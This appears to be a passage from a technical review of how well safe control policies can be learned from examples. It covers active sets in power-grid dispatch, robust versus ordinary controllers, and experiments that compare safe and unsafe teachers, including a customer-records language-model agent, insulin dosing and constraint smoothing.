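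The algorithm was tested on 15 grids with 3 to 1,951 buses. In one version of the test, each load varied independently around its forecast, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 3%. When the search stopped, the algorithm had listed ten or fewer active sets for eleven of the grids. It had listed three for the 1,888-bus grid and 24 for the 300-bus grid.

These lists leave out rare sets. On the 300-bus grid, about 130 of the 17,842 samples in the final check had an active set not among the 24. But omitting them hardly affected performance. A policy that tried all 24 formulas and kept the cheapest safe result found the optimum in 99.2% of 20,000 new cases.

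The main exception was a 240-bus grid. The search had found 2,993 active sets when it reached its limit of 22,000 samples, and 8% of further samples still produced new ones. Misra and colleagues suspect that this grid and a 200-bus grid with 174 sets are atypical because engineers made both by simplifying larger networks.

A safe policy can also need fewer pieces than the cheapest safe policy, as on the 200-bus grid. Ng and colleagues tested that grid's ten most common formulas on 5,000 new demands. At least one of the ten met every limit in every case, but the optimal formula was among them in only 47.6% of cases. On most of the other grids, a small set of formulas either gave the optimum or broke a limit.

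### Most limits never switch

Deka and Misra (2019), in *Learning for DC-OPF*, looked at why so few active sets occur. With loads again varying by 3%, they found 78 active sets in 50,000 samples on the 300-bus grid. About 97% of the generator limits and 99% of the line limits never switched between active and inactive, which leaves only about 17 of the 1,192 constraints that did. Seventeen constraints switching independently could produce 131,072 combinations, but far fewer occurred because the switches were correlated.

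Deka and Misra then trained networks on 40,000 examples to predict the active set from demand. On the 300-bus grid, the network's top prediction was correct about 94% of the time, and the correct set was among its top three predictions more than 99% of the time. Two-layer networks did as well as five-layer ones. These figures weight each region by how often it occurs, so a network could score this well without learning the rarest regions.

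### Nearly every sample a new active set

Robson, Jamei and colleagues (2019), in *Learning an Optimally Reduced Formulation of OPF through Meta-optimization*, found far more active sets. They varied each load by up to 15% in either direction, and generator capacities, line ratings and line reactances (which affect how power divides between routes) by up to 10%. The table compares their counts from 10,000 samples with the lists of Misra and colleagues, who also tried loads spread evenly over a range of ±9%.

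| Buses | Misra and colleagues, normal, 3% | Misra and colleagues, even spread, ±9% | Robson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 57 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 73 | 19 | 130 | 48 |
| 118 | 2 | 2 | 122 |
| 162 | 7 | 17 | 513 |
| 300 | 24 | 293 | 5,145 |
| 1,354 | – | – | 9,506 |
| 1,951 | 5 | 11 | – |
| 2,853 | – | – | 10,000 |
| 9,241 | – | – | 10,000 |

On the largest grids, no two of the 10,000 samples shared an active set.

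Much of the disagreement comes from the range of inputs. On the 300-bus grid, replacing the normal distribution with the uniform one raised the number of active sets from 24 to 293. The uniform distribution has a standard deviation of 5.2%, so it is wider as well as flatter. Ng and colleagues varied only the width. With standard deviations of 1% to 3%, the number of active sets on this grid soon levelled off, but at 4% and 5% it was still growing after 10,000 samples. Small variations keep demand near the forecast, where most constraints stay either active or inactive, while larger variations make more of them switch. Robson and colleagues also varied capacities and ratings, which changes the demand at which a constraint becomes active.

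Grid size matters because a larger grid has more limits that could switch between active and inactive, but a small number of switching limits is enough to give every sample a different active set. Suppose $k$ limits are each active half the time, independently. Two samples then have the same active set with probability $2^{-k}$. Ten thousand samples form about 50 million pairs, so with $k=30$ the expected number of matching pairs is only 0.05. If each limit is active 10% of the time, it takes about 105 limits to get the same result. The 2,853-bus grid has 16,750 inequality constraints, so fewer than 1% of them would need to switch for every sample to be unique. On the grids with 1,888 and 1,951 buses, by contrast, variations of 3% moved hardly any limits across their thresholds.

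The 73-bus grid is an exception, with fewer active sets in the widest range. It consists of three identical areas, and Deka and Misra point out that it has generators with identical costs, so dispatches with different active sets can cost the same. The count may therefore depend on how the solver breaks ties.

### Predicting limits one by one

Almost every sample has a new active set, so a network cannot learn the sets as separate categories. Robson and colleagues instead trained networks to predict whether each limit would be active. A solver then computed the dispatch using only the limits predicted to be active. It checked the result against the other limits, added any that were violated, and solved again until the dispatch violated none. The final dispatch is always optimal, and the quality of the predictions affects how much time the method saves compared with solving the full problem.

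| Buses | Active sets in 10,000 samples | Time saved | Time saved with perfect predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | 122 | 44.8% | 47.6% |
| 162 | 513 | 36.9% | 47.3% |
| 300 | 5,145 | 23.2% | 45.7% |
| 588 | 5,004 | 24.6% | 57.0% |
| 1,354 | 9,506 | −9.9% | 47.0% |

Robson and colleagues conclude that how hard a grid is to learn depends more on its number of active sets than on its size. Their best evidence is that the grids with 300 and 588 buses have similar numbers of active sets and similar savings. This supports the learning claim in the conjecture, but a simpler explanation also fits. A grid with more active sets usually has more limits that switch, and a single missed limit forces the solver to start another round. A network that predicts each switching limit with 99% accuracy gets all of them right 82% of the time when there are 20, but only 37% of the time when there are 100.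 The savings would therefore shrink as the number of switching limits grows, even if each limit were equally easy to learn.

### How many regions a training set misses

If a region contains a share $p$ of all tasks, $N$ random training tasks all miss it with probability $(1-p)^N$. For a region with 0.1% of tasks and 1,000 training tasks, this is

$$0.999^{1000}\approx0.37.$$

With 4,603 training tasks, the probability of missing a region that contains 0.1% of tasks falls to 1%. Missing one such region affects only one new task in a thousand, so the total share of tasks in missed regions matters more. Suppose 100 regions contain 0.1% of tasks each, and a few common regions contain the other 90%. A thousand training tasks miss 37 of the small regions on average, so 3.7% of new tasks fall into a region with no training example. If all tasks are instead spread over 1,000 regions of this size,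 the share is 37%.

For $K$ regions of any sizes, the expected share of new tasks in missed regions is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i(1-p_i)^N\ \le\ \frac{K}{eN},$$

because each term is largest when $p_i=1/(N+1)$. With 437 regions, as in the double integrator with a 15-step horizon, and 10,000 random examples, at most 1.6% of new tasks are expected to fall into a missed region. The bound says nothing once there are more than about $2.7N$ regions.

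The large grids studied by Robson and colleagues are probably in that position. Their 1,354-bus grid had 9,506 distinct active sets in 10,000 samples, so at least 9,012 of the sets occurred exactly once. Under the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next sample has an unseen active set is about equal to the share of samples whose set occurred only once, which here is at least 90%.

The error can be small even in a new region. Steepness still limits how far the correct action can move from that of the nearest training task, and an unseen combination can consist of limits that were often active separately in training. For example, *Learning the LMP-Load Coupling From Data* (2016) predicts regions to forecast the price at each bus, which is the cost of supplying one more unit of power there. On a 118-bus grid with fixed line limits, its classifier chose the right region for only 67% of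 demands, yet its price forecasts were 97% accurate on average. Most mistakes were between neighbouring regions, which differ in one active constraint and have similar prices.

### Choosing training cases by active set

If rare regions cause large errors, adding examples from those regions should help. Li and colleagues tested this in an active-learning study on *AC-OPF*, the full nonlinear version of the problem, where the map from demand to dispatch is no longer piecewise affine. They varied loads more widely than Robson and colleagues did. Each case started from a low, middle or high demand level, between 55% and 100% of the standard load. They then changed demand by a regional factor of up to 20% and added separate random noise at each bus.

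One network learned to predict the dispatch from 2,000 solved cases, and a second learned to predict which limits would be active. In every round, the method added 300 cases in four steps:

1. It divided the possible demands into 30 groups and gave more of the new cases to groups where the first network's error was most sensitive to small changes in demand.
2. Within each group, it selected some solved test cases, 40% of them the worst predicted and the rest at random.
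3. For each selected case, it looked for unsolved cases with a similar predicted active set.
4. It solved the closest of these and added it to the training data.

Li and colleagues compared sampling by active set with random selection and with the method of *Bucketized Active Sampling for Learning ACOPF* (2022), which divides demands into groups but ignores active sets. Averaged over ten runs, sampling by active set gave the best results on both the mean error and the 70th, 80th and 90th percentiles. Random selection did worst on the percentiles, and the grouping method came second. The paper plots the errors without listing them, so its clearest figures are for the reduction in solved cases, which was at least 600 on each of the grids with 300 and 1,354 buses.

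Raising the share of worst-predicted cases in step 2 consistently lowered the 90th percentile of the error, but the mean error was lowest at middle values. This suggests that choosing new cases similar to badly predicted ones might reduce large errors even without information about active sets, which could also explain the method's success. Li and colleagues did not test a version that kept step 2 but matched cases by demand alone, so their results do not separate the effect of this choice from the effect of using active sets.

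In the two-bus example, the network that underestimated the cost just past the cheap generator's limit was accurate well inside the common region. At a demand of 30.16, it estimated a cost of 302.1, and the true cost was 301.6. Training with more examples beyond the limit reduced the error at a demand of 40.51 from 11.8 to 6.7 but did not eliminate it, even though the problem has only one input and one kink.

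### Real demand and dispatch over time

Researchers usually choose the range of demand themselves. *Revisiting Deep AC-OPF* (2025) describes random variation around a standard load as the common approach and uses ±50%. *Scalable Bilevel Optimization for Generating Maximally Representative OPF Datasets* (2023) varies loads from half to twice their standard values. *OPF-Learn* (2021) searches for unusual active sets and finds significantly more in 10,000 samples than ordinary sampling around the standard load does, though the number it found was still rising on every grid with more than five buses. The number of active sets in these studies depends heavily on the chosen range of demand, which may not match the range an operator faces.

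Real demand follows a daily cycle and can swing by much more than a 3% forecast error. *Learning the LMP-Load Coupling From Data* simulated five days on its 118-bus grid with a daily load curve, 10% noise at each bus and varying line limits. It found 181 regions in 1,152 samples. The small variations used by Misra and colleagues better model the minutes after a forecast, when an operator corrects a dispatch that is already nearly right.

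Market data suggest that few limits are active at any one time. Radovanovic and colleagues used six months of prices at 929 nodes of the Southwest Power Pool, a US electricity market, to infer which lines were congested. They found that only a very small subset of lines was congested almost all the time. Many different active sets are still possible, since there are about $2.6\times10^{23}$ ways to choose ten congested lines out of 1,000.

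*Learning to Optimally Dispatch Power* (2025) provides the most direct comparison between simulated and real demand, using almost two years of data from a national grid. Networks that copied a solver did very well when demand and generation were drawn uniformly at random. On the real data, they were much less accurate and sometimes violated constraints. The paper attributes this to seasonal changes and irregular distributions, but does not establish whether unfamiliar active sets were the cause.

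A power station can change its output only so fast, so its current output limits what it can do next. *Learning the LMP-Load Coupling From Data* added these *ramp limits* but still predicted prices from current demand alone. Accuracy was 96% when stations could change output quickly, 85% at a medium rate and 45% when they were slow. The borders between regions now depended on the previous dispatch, which the predictor did not receive as an input.

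Misra, Robson, Li and their colleagues all treat each dispatch as a separate problem, so in their experiments a network's mistake at noon cannot leave a power station unable to meet demand at one o'clock. The goal is always to meet demand at the lowest cost, so these studies test new demands but not new kinds of task.

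## Experiments comparing safe and unsafe teachers on unseen tasks

Slutzky and colleagues tested whether safe policies transfer worse than unsafe ones by training the same kind of learner to copy either a safe teacher or one that ignores safety. The copy of the safe teacher did worse on new tasks in all three of their settings. The power-grid studies could not make this comparison because they never trained a network on the same grid without its safety limits. Slutzky and colleagues' paper appeared in May 2026, and there seems to be no published reply or independent replication yet.

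### Two kinds of safety

Slutzky and colleagues distinguish *risk avoidance* from *risk handling*. Risk avoidance means staying out of banned states that the agent knows in advance, such as restricted airspace. Risk handling means still performing well despite disturbances, such as a gust of wind or a phishing message. Only risk avoidance adds the kind of constraints that divide a policy into critical regions.

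The experiments compare imitation errors rather than rewards because safety requirements can lower the best reward that any agent could earn. However, imitation error doesn't measure how often an agent acts unsafely. A quadcopter that follows its teacher to within a centimetre can still hit the corner of an obstacle, and one that stays twice as far from the obstacle as its teacher does is safe despite its large imitation error.

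### Ordinary and robust control

The theory covers linear systems of the form

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+Dw_t,$$

where $x$ is the state, $u$ the action and $w$ a disturbance. The task is the cost matrix $Q$, and the cost is the sum of $x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top Ru_t$ over time, with $R$ fixed.

The unsafe teacher minimises the expected cost when the disturbances are random and average zero. The best policy is then the *linear-quadratic regulator*, $u=K_{\text{unsafe}}(Q)\,x$, with

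$$K_{\text{unsafe}}(Q)=-(R+B^\top PB)^{-1}B^\top PA.$$

The matrix $P$ gives the cost still to come from each state, and it solves the *Riccati equation*

$$P=Q+A^\top PA-A^\top PB(R+B^\top PB)^{-1}B^\top PA.$$

The safe teacher instead minimises the ratio of the cost to the total squared size of the disturbances under worst-case disturbances, an approach called *$H_\infty$-robust control*. This policy is also linear in the state, $u=K_{\text{safe}}(Q)\,x$, so the learner has to learn a map from the task matrix $Q$ to the controller matrix $K_{\text{safe}}(Q)$.

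A system with one state variable shows how the two maps differ. Let $a$, $b$, $r$ and $q$ be the one-dimensional versions of $A$, $B$, $R$ and $Q$, with $a$ between 0 and 1 and $b$ positive, and let the action be $u=-kx$. Each step multiplies the state by $c=a-bk$. Apart from a constant factor, the two teachers choose the gain $k$ to minimise

$$\frac{q+rk^2}{1-c^2}\ \text{ (ordinary)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{q+rk^2}{(1-|c|)^2}\ \text{ (robust)}.$$

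Independent random disturbances partly cancel, but the effects of the worst disturbance add up because it keeps pushing in the most harmful direction. The penalty for a slowly fading state therefore becomes much larger.

Slutzky and colleagues solve the robust problem exactly for small $q$, where the best gain is $\frac{b}{r(1-a)}q$. The same calculation shows that the gain stops growing at $a/b$, where the action cancels the old state in a single step. For $a=0.5$ and $b=r=1$, the gains are:

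| Task weight $q$ | Ordinary gain | Robust gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.057 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.118 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.266 | 0.5 |

The ordinary gain has a slope of at most 2/3, and the robust gain rises with a slope of 2 before leveling off. In one dimension the robust map is always steeper by a factor of $(1+a)/a$, which is 3 here and more than 2 for every stable system.

The robust map also has two pieces, one steep and one flat, even without an imposed limit. But a learner would have more trouble with the steep piece than with the kink where they meet, because beyond the kink the gain is the same for every task.

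### What the theorem guarantees

No such simple formula exists with more state variables, so Slutzky and colleagues derived an upper bound on the steepness of one map and a lower bound on the steepness of the other. The norm $\lVert M\rVert$ is the largest factor by which a matrix $M$ can stretch a vector, and $\beta=\lVert B\rVert^2\lVert R^{-1}\rVert$.

For the ordinary controller, they showed that one round of the Riccati equation brings any two candidates for $P$ closer together. A small change in $Q$ can therefore change $P$ only a little, and this carries over to the controller:

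$$\text{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}})\ \le\ 2\lVert A\rVert\,\lVert B\rVert\,\lVert R^{-1}\rVert\,(1+2\beta).$$

For the robust controller, they looked only at tasks that split the system into separate one-dimensional problems. The exact formula for the gain then shows that the map is at least as steep as a certain value. Together, the two bounds give

$$\frac{\text{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}})}{\text{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}})}\ \ge\ \frac{\alpha^3}{\lVert A\rVert\,(2+4\beta)}.$$

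$\alpha$ is at most 1, and it equals 1 if the same direction of the state fades most slowly, responds most strongly to control and takes the least effort to control.

The theorem needs three assumptions:

- Disturbances must fade quickly, with $\lVert A\rVert<1/(1+\sqrt2(1+\beta))$. This never allows $\lVert A\rVert$ to exceed 0.414.
- The matrices $A$, $B$ and $D$ must be symmetric and must commute with one another and with $R$, so that the system has directions that do not interact.
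- The direction that determines $\alpha$ must not lose its whole state in one step when left alone, and disturbances must be able to reach it.

The guaranteed ratio can be arbitrarily large, but it can also fall below one, and then the theorem does not show that the robust map is steeper. In one of the paper's simulations, $\beta$ is 0.25 and $\alpha$ is at least 0.9. At $\alpha=0.9$ the guarantee is $0.243/\lVert A\rVert$, which is nearly 5 when $\lVert A\rVert=0.05$. The guarantee falls below one when $\lVert A\rVert$ exceeds 0.243, and the first assumption allows values up to 0.361. The last step of the proof omits a factor of $1/(1-\lVert A\rVert)$. Keeping that factor would make the guarantee exceed one for every value of $\lVert A\rVert$ allowed here.

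Slutzky and colleagues also estimated the ratio numerically. For random systems with four and eight state variables, they computed both controllers for thousands of tasks and found the steepest change in each between any two tasks. The estimate was consistently above one, even for systems not chosen to satisfy the assumptions.

### Where the robust controller switches formulas

Without limits on states or actions, the robust problem has no active constraints in the usual sense, but its proof contains something similar. When the system splits into separate directions, its worst-case cost is the largest of the directions' worst-case costs. Slutzky and colleagues call the direction with the largest cost the *active index*. If a new task has a different active index, the controller follows a different formula, so robust control also divides the space of tasks into regions.

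The map can be extremely steep at the borders between these regions. Take two separate copies of the one-dimensional system in the table, disturbed equally strongly, and fix the first task weight at 0.1. The first direction is the worst one as long as the second weight is below 0.1. The paper's formulas give these gains for the second direction:

| Second weight | Gain in the second direction |
|---|---|
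| 0.09 | 0.120 |
| 0.099 | 0.173 |
| 0.0999 | 0.191 |
| 0.1 | 0.200 |

The slope averages about 88 over the last 0.0001 before the border and grows without limit closer to it, like the slope of a square root near zero. The gain is continuous, but the Lipschitz constant of this map is infinite. In this example, the map is hardest to learn at the borders between pieces.

Safety does not require this steepness, however. As long as the first direction determines the worst case, the second gain can vary without raising the worst-case cost, so many controllers are equally robust. Slutzky and colleagues chose a standard one as the teacher. Their appendix describes another controller, which solves each direction separately. It has the same worst-case cost, and in this example its slope never exceeds 2. Robustness alone makes the teacher three times as steep here, and the rest of the steepness comes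 from the choice of teacher. Nobody seems to have tested whether learners transfer better from the smoother controller.

### Linear control with many training tasks

The first learning experiment by Slutzky and colleagues used systems with ten state variables. In one version, a network received the matrix $Q$ and learned to output the teacher's controller. It trained on 64,000 tasks with the exact controller for each, which they call the infinite-sample case. In the other, it trained on 800 tasks and saw only the teacher's actions in 400 random states for each task.

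The table includes their quadcopter experiment, which uses the same measure. This measure is the squared error divided by the squared size of the teacher's output, multiplied by 10,000, so a value of 100 means the learner is typically off by 10%.

| Setting | Teacher | Training tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, exact controllers | robust | 1.21 | 1,265.53 |
| Linear, exact controllers | ordinary | 13.21 | 14.16 |
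| Linear, sampled actions | robust | 2.16 | 4,018.10 |
| Linear, sampled actions | ordinary | 1.36 | 33.76 |
| Quadcopter | avoids banned cubes | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Quadcopter | handles disturbances | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| Quadcopter | ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.81 |

With exact controllers, the ordinary teacher's student did almost as well on new tasks as on its training tasks, with a typical error of 4%. The robust teacher's student had an error of 36% on new tasks, even though it had fitted its training tasks more closely. The network was therefore large enough to match the robust teacher on 64,000 training tasks, but it interpolated poorly between them. This supports the claim that some safe policies are hard to learn from examples, but not the claim that they need larger networks.

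The gap persisted in larger systems but narrowed in relative terms. The robust student's error on new tasks was 89 times the ordinary student's with ten state variables, 50 times with 15 and 31 times with 20. With 20 state variables, the robust teacher was also harder to copy on the training tasks, where its student's error was 187.80, compared with 45.71 for the ordinary student.

The theorem does not cover these systems, because $\lVert A\rVert$ is 0.5. Slutzky and colleagues measured the steepness of the maps only in smaller systems. Steepness is a plausible cause of the gap, but the experiment does not separate it from other differences between the teachers.

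### A quadcopter among banned cubes

In the quadcopter experiment, a simulated drone with 12 state variables has two seconds to fly to a target. The student trained on 30 of the 40 targets, which all lie in a horizontal plane, and was tested on the other ten. Slutzky and colleagues trained three teachers. One ignored safety, another avoided 25 randomly placed cubes, and the third faced an opponent network that could push the drone with a force of up to 20% of its weight.

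The teacher that handled disturbances had no banned regions, yet its student's error (194) was at least as large as that of the student whose teacher avoided 25 cubes (145). The difference is not significant by the paper's criterion. All three teachers had the same limits on rotor speed. A large gap between safe and unsafe teachers therefore does not require extra constraints.

The cubes could have made the best policy jump, since the best route can switch from one side of a cube to the other between neighbouring targets. But the teacher was a neural network with a continuous output, so its policy could at most change very steeply there. It had also learned to avoid the cubes through a large penalty rather than a hard constraint. The student therefore never had to copy a true jump or a policy made of exact critical regions.

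Training length could also explain part of the gap. The unsafe teacher trained for 200 rounds, while the safe ones trained for up to 1,000 so that they would perform comparably. Longer training may have made their policies more irregular for reasons unrelated to safety. Training an unsafe teacher for just as long would have tested this.

Slutzky and colleagues did not count the regions in any of these policies or vary the number of cubes. An experiment with 5, 10 and 25 cubes and the same training schedule would have come much closer to testing the conjecture.

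### A customer-records agent

The third experiment used LLaMA-3.2, a language model with one billion parameters, as the student. The student had to create and update records in customer relationship management (CRM) software through a text version of a web browser. The teacher was GPT-5.2, a much larger model, which received the task either alone or with seven safety rules. For example, the rules required it to warn the user before saving personal data or entering a phone number that didn't have exactly ten digits. The student did not receive the rules and had to learn them from the teacher's actions.

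The experiments used 30 types of task, such as creating an account with a name, a phone number and a state. The student trained on 24 of them. The error is the percentage of the student's actions that did not exactly match the teacher's.

| Teacher | Training tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| with safety rules | 16.48% | 25.94% |
| without safety rules | 15.77% | 16.93% |

The unsafe teacher's student was barely worse on new types of task, while the safe teacher's student made about 50% more errors.

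However, the measure may have produced this gap. Warnings are free text, so the measure counts an error when a student warns the user at the right moment but in different words. The safe teacher's demonstrations contain 2,673 actions, 324 (12%) of which are in excess of the unsafe teacher's total, and most of these extra actions are presumably warnings. If the safe teacher's student got all the extra actions wrong on new tasks and made errors on the rest as often as the unsafe teacher's student did, its total error would be 27%, close to the observed 25.94%.

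This calculation is rough because it uses the share of extra actions across all 30 types of task, not just the six in the test. But by this calculation, the result is compatible with a student that warned correctly every time. The test environment can check automatically whether an agent broke a rule, and the number of violations would have settled the question, but Slutzky and colleagues report only the matches.

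Other safety training for language-model agents has carried over to unfamiliar settings. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* introduces MOSAIC, which trains agents to plan, check the plan for safety, and then act or refuse. On benchmarks that differed from the training tasks, it reduced harmful behaviour by up to 50% and preserved or improved performance on harmless tasks. This is consistent with the CRM result, since safety can carry over to new tasks but less well than the ability to perform them. MOSAIC agents also reason explicitly about safety, whereas the CRM student only copied actions.

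### New patients instead of new tasks

Slutzky and colleagues cite several studies as evidence that safe behaviour often fails to transfer even when the ability to perform a task does. In one of them, *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Kwon, Lamp and Feng tested agents that recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated people with diabetes. They trained the agents with eight safe reinforcement-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error under a limit on unsafe outcomes. Each agent trained on one patient and then treated nine others.

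Seven of the eight algorithms kept the training patient's blood glucose in the healthy range 83% to 89% of the time. For new patients, this fell to between 74% and 78%. An index of clinical risk, which was between 3.3 and 4.8 for the training patient, rose by 1.6 to 2.8 points for new patients. The eighth algorithm kept glucose in range less than 40% of the time even for the patient it had trained on.

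These results show that safety learned on one patient can fail on another, but they provide little evidence on whether safety transfers worse than task performance. Keeping glucose in range is both the task and the safety requirement, and the study did not include agents trained without safety limits. The goal also stayed the same across patients, while their responses to insulin differed in ways the agents could not observe directly. An agent trained on one patient has no way to learn how treatment should vary between patients, even if the right rule is simple.

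Kwon and colleagues then added a *shield*, which checks an agent's recommendations before the patient receives them. It predicts the effects of the agent's most likely choices, using a model of blood glucose that adapts to each patient's recent data, and makes the dangerous choices less probable. It also has fixed emergency rules, such as giving carbohydrates when glucose is very low. The agents did not need retraining.

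For patients with type 2 diabetes and an insulin pump, the shield raised the time in range from 82% to 95% for one algorithm and from 79% to 93% for another. For those without a pump, the gains ranged from 0.7 to 11.8 percentage points, and glucose levels became more variable under three algorithms. The large gains suggest that the agents failed partly because they lacked information about the patient, but don't prove it, since the shield might also have helped with the original patient.

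### New combinations of constraints

A policy can also receive the constraints as part of its task. In *Vision-Language Guided Safe Dynamic Manipulation via Object-Centric Transformers*, Saxena, Kroemer and Bajcsy trained a simulated robot arm to pull a cereal box from under another box on a cluttered table. For each object, the policy receives one of four rules: never touch it, touch it only gently, touch it freely, or never move over it. In the full system, VLTSafe, a vision-language model chooses the rules from a photograph.

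Saxena and colleagues compared three policies with about the same number of parameters, a plain network and two *transformers*. The transformers process every object with the same weights and combine information between objects using a mechanism called attention. The transformer used in VLTSafe restricted most of this attention to nearby objects. The table shows how often each policy completed the task without breaking a rule, with six objects in both training and testing.

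| Policy | Every object fragile | Random rule for each object |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 82% | 40.5% |
| Transformer, unrestricted attention | 85.5% | 60.3% |
| Transformer, nearby objects | 95.5% | 78.5% |

Random rules made the problem much harder, although they were often looser than a ban on touching anything. The policy now had to adapt to which rule applied to which object, and four rules for six objects allow up to 4,096 combinations. The number of constraints does not explain the added difficulty. The plain network's performance dropped the most, probably not because of its size, since all three policies were about equally large. A transformer can reuse what it learns about fragile objects wherever one appears, without learning each combination separately.

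A policy trained with each object's rule fixed across episodes lost 12.5% of its success when the rules became random. Policies trained with random rules did better on new combinations, but their advantage shrank quickly as Saxena and colleagues added objects.

Saxena and colleagues also took policies trained with six fragile objects on the table and tested them with up to 12. Safe success fell by 29% when attention was restricted to nearby objects and by 60.5% when it was not. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to varying the number of constraints. But more objects also leave less room to move, and they do not report how well an ideal controller would have done. There is also no comparison with policies that ignore safety, so the results cannot show how much of the loss is specific to safety.

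Tasks can also differ in the safety limit itself. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a single policy that takes the permitted amount of unsafe behaviour as an input. They wanted a car, for example, to drive more cautiously in a crowded city than on an empty motorway without learning a new policy. The policy was trained with only a few limits and adapted to unseen ones, with better safety and task performance than the alternatives they tested.

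The theory explains why practising on a few limits can be enough, but much of the explanation comes from assuming that each action's expected reward and expected harm are polynomial functions of the limit, apart from small random deviations. Under this assumption, the error in estimating them shrinks as the number of practised limits grows. Polynomials have no kinks or jumps, so the assumption would poorly fit problems where a slightly tighter limit calls for a completely different action.

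The task here is also a single number, so every new limit is close to one the policy was trained on. In the ten-variable systems of Slutzky and colleagues, the cost matrices have 55 independent entries, and even 64,000 training tasks are sparse in a space that large. The student of the ordinary controller still did well in these systems, so the number of task dimensions alone cannot explain why the robust controller was so hard to copy.

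## Experiments that smooth the constraints or enforce them outside the network

Slutzky and colleagues changed the whole teacher when they added safety, so their safe and unsafe teachers differed in many ways. A more targeted test keeps the constraints and changes only how they are applied to the learner. If the kinks between regions make a safe policy hard to learn, rounding them off should help. If the difficulty is staying within the limits, having a separate step correct the network's actions should help.

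### How a log barrier rounds off the kinks

A *log barrier* replaces a hard limit with a penalty that is small far from the limit and grows without bound close to it. For the clipped map, the problem becomes

$$\min_u\ \tfrac12(u-t)^2-\eta\left[\log(1-u)+\log(1+u)\right],$$

where $\eta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$t=u+\frac{2\eta u}{1-u^2}.$$

For every task $t$, exactly one action between −1 and 1 satisfies this equation, and it changes smoothly with $t$. With $\eta=0.01$, the actions are:

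| Task | Hard limits | Log barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.487 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.903 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.995 |

Smoothing has merged the three pieces into one curve, whose slope is close to 1 in the middle, about ½ at $t=1$ and close to 0 far beyond the limit. Pfrommer and colleagues (2023) proved that the slope of an MPC policy with a log barrier is always a weighted average of the slopes for the different active sets, so smoothing cannot make the policy steeper than the steepest of these.

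Smoothing makes the plan worse. They prove that the smoothed plan is at most $\sqrt{2\nu\eta/\alpha}$ away from the best one, where $\alpha$ is the smallest curvature of the cost function and $\nu$ grows with the number of constraints. For the clipped map, this bound is 0.2, and the largest actual distance is about 0.1.

A smaller $\eta$ reduces the gap but makes the bends sharper. Pfrommer, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Imitation Learning for Barrier Model Predictive Control*, showed that no smoothing method can avoid this tradeoff. If the slope changes by $\Delta$ at a kink, any smooth policy within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the original must somewhere change its slope at a rate of at least $\Delta^2/(144\varepsilon)$. This bound depends on how sharp the kinks are, not how many there are. Near a single limit, the barrier's error is at most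 $\sqrt\eta$ and its slope changes at a rate of at most $1/(4\sqrt\eta)$, so halving the error doubles the sharpness of the bend.

### Why a smoother teacher should need fewer examples

The sample-complexity argument of Pfrommer and colleagues rests on an earlier theorem about copying smooth teachers. It makes three assumptions:

- The slopes of both policies change at a rate of at most $L_1$.
- Small errors of size $\Delta$ in the teacher's actions move later states by at most $\gamma\Delta$.
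- After $N$ training trajectories, the learner very probably matches the teacher's actions to within $\varepsilon_0/N$ and its slopes to within $\varepsilon_1/N$ along a new trajectory of the teacher.

If $N$ is at least $16\gamma^2L_1\varepsilon_0$ and at least $4\gamma\varepsilon_1$, the learner's states then very probably stay within $8\gamma\varepsilon_0/N$ of the teacher's.

In the theorem, the required number of trajectories grows with $L_1$ and does not depend explicitly on the number of regions. With hard limits, the slope jumps at every kink, so $L_1$ is infinite and the theorem does not apply. A barrier makes $L_1$ finite. The first bound on $L_1$ grew like $1/\eta^2$ as $\eta$ shrank, and the follow-up paper reduced this to about $1/\eta$ at worst.

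This is a good reason to prefer smooth teachers, but weaker evidence that kinks prevent learning. The third assumption already presupposes that the learner improves steadily with more data. A policy with kinks also has a finite Lipschitz constant, so the simpler error bound based on steepness still holds.

### Tests of smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* is a simpler way to round off kinks. It averages the hard controller's actions over randomly shifted copies of the current state. Its trade-off between smoothness and closeness to the hard controller is optimal up to a constant factor, but the averaging does not take the controller's objective into account.

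Pfrommer and colleagues give the example of a state $x$ that doubles at every step unless the controller acts, so that an action $u$ takes it to $2x+u$. The controller uses $u=-2x$, clipped at ±1, which brings any state between −½ and ½ to zero in one step. Suppose we smooth the controller by averaging its action over random shifts of the state, spread evenly between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$, with $\sigma$ above ½. Near zero, the averaged action is $-x/\sigma$, so each step multiplies the state by $2-1/\sigma$. If $\sigma$ exceeds 1, the state moves away from zero. Averaging can also make the controller break limits on the state. A barrier takes these limits into account and smooths less in the directions where they restrict the plan.

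Pfrommer and colleagues compared the two methods on the toy system with 261 pieces. They smoothed its MPC controller to many degrees and trained four-layer networks on 20 to 50 trajectories of 20 steps, which is fewer than four states per piece on average. Among the smoother controllers, the networks copied the barrier controllers more accurately than the randomly smoothed ones.

However, they measured each network's error against its own smoothed teacher. A heavily smoothed teacher can be easy to copy and still control the system badly. They did not report how much the networks differed from the original controller, which would show whether easier learning makes up for the teacher's worse control.

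In *Efficient Learning of Differentiable MPC Policies on the GPU* (November 2026), Zhang, Schwan and colleagues run a cleaner test of the kinks. They keep an MPC solver inside the policy and train only the weights in its cost function. Training uses the gradient of the plan with respect to these weights, and this gradient jumps when the active set changes.

In one small example, a double integrator has to follow a target that its force limit puts out of reach, and training adjusts a single weight. Training stalled with hard limits or weak smoothing, but with enough smoothing the weight reached its best value, 1.1, from starting values of both 0.1 and 10. Nothing else changed between these runs, so the sharpness of the limits caused the failure here. Flat stretches may have contributed as much as kinks, though, because the gradient is zero wherever the limits fix the whole plan. The example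 also has only one number to learn and no new tasks.

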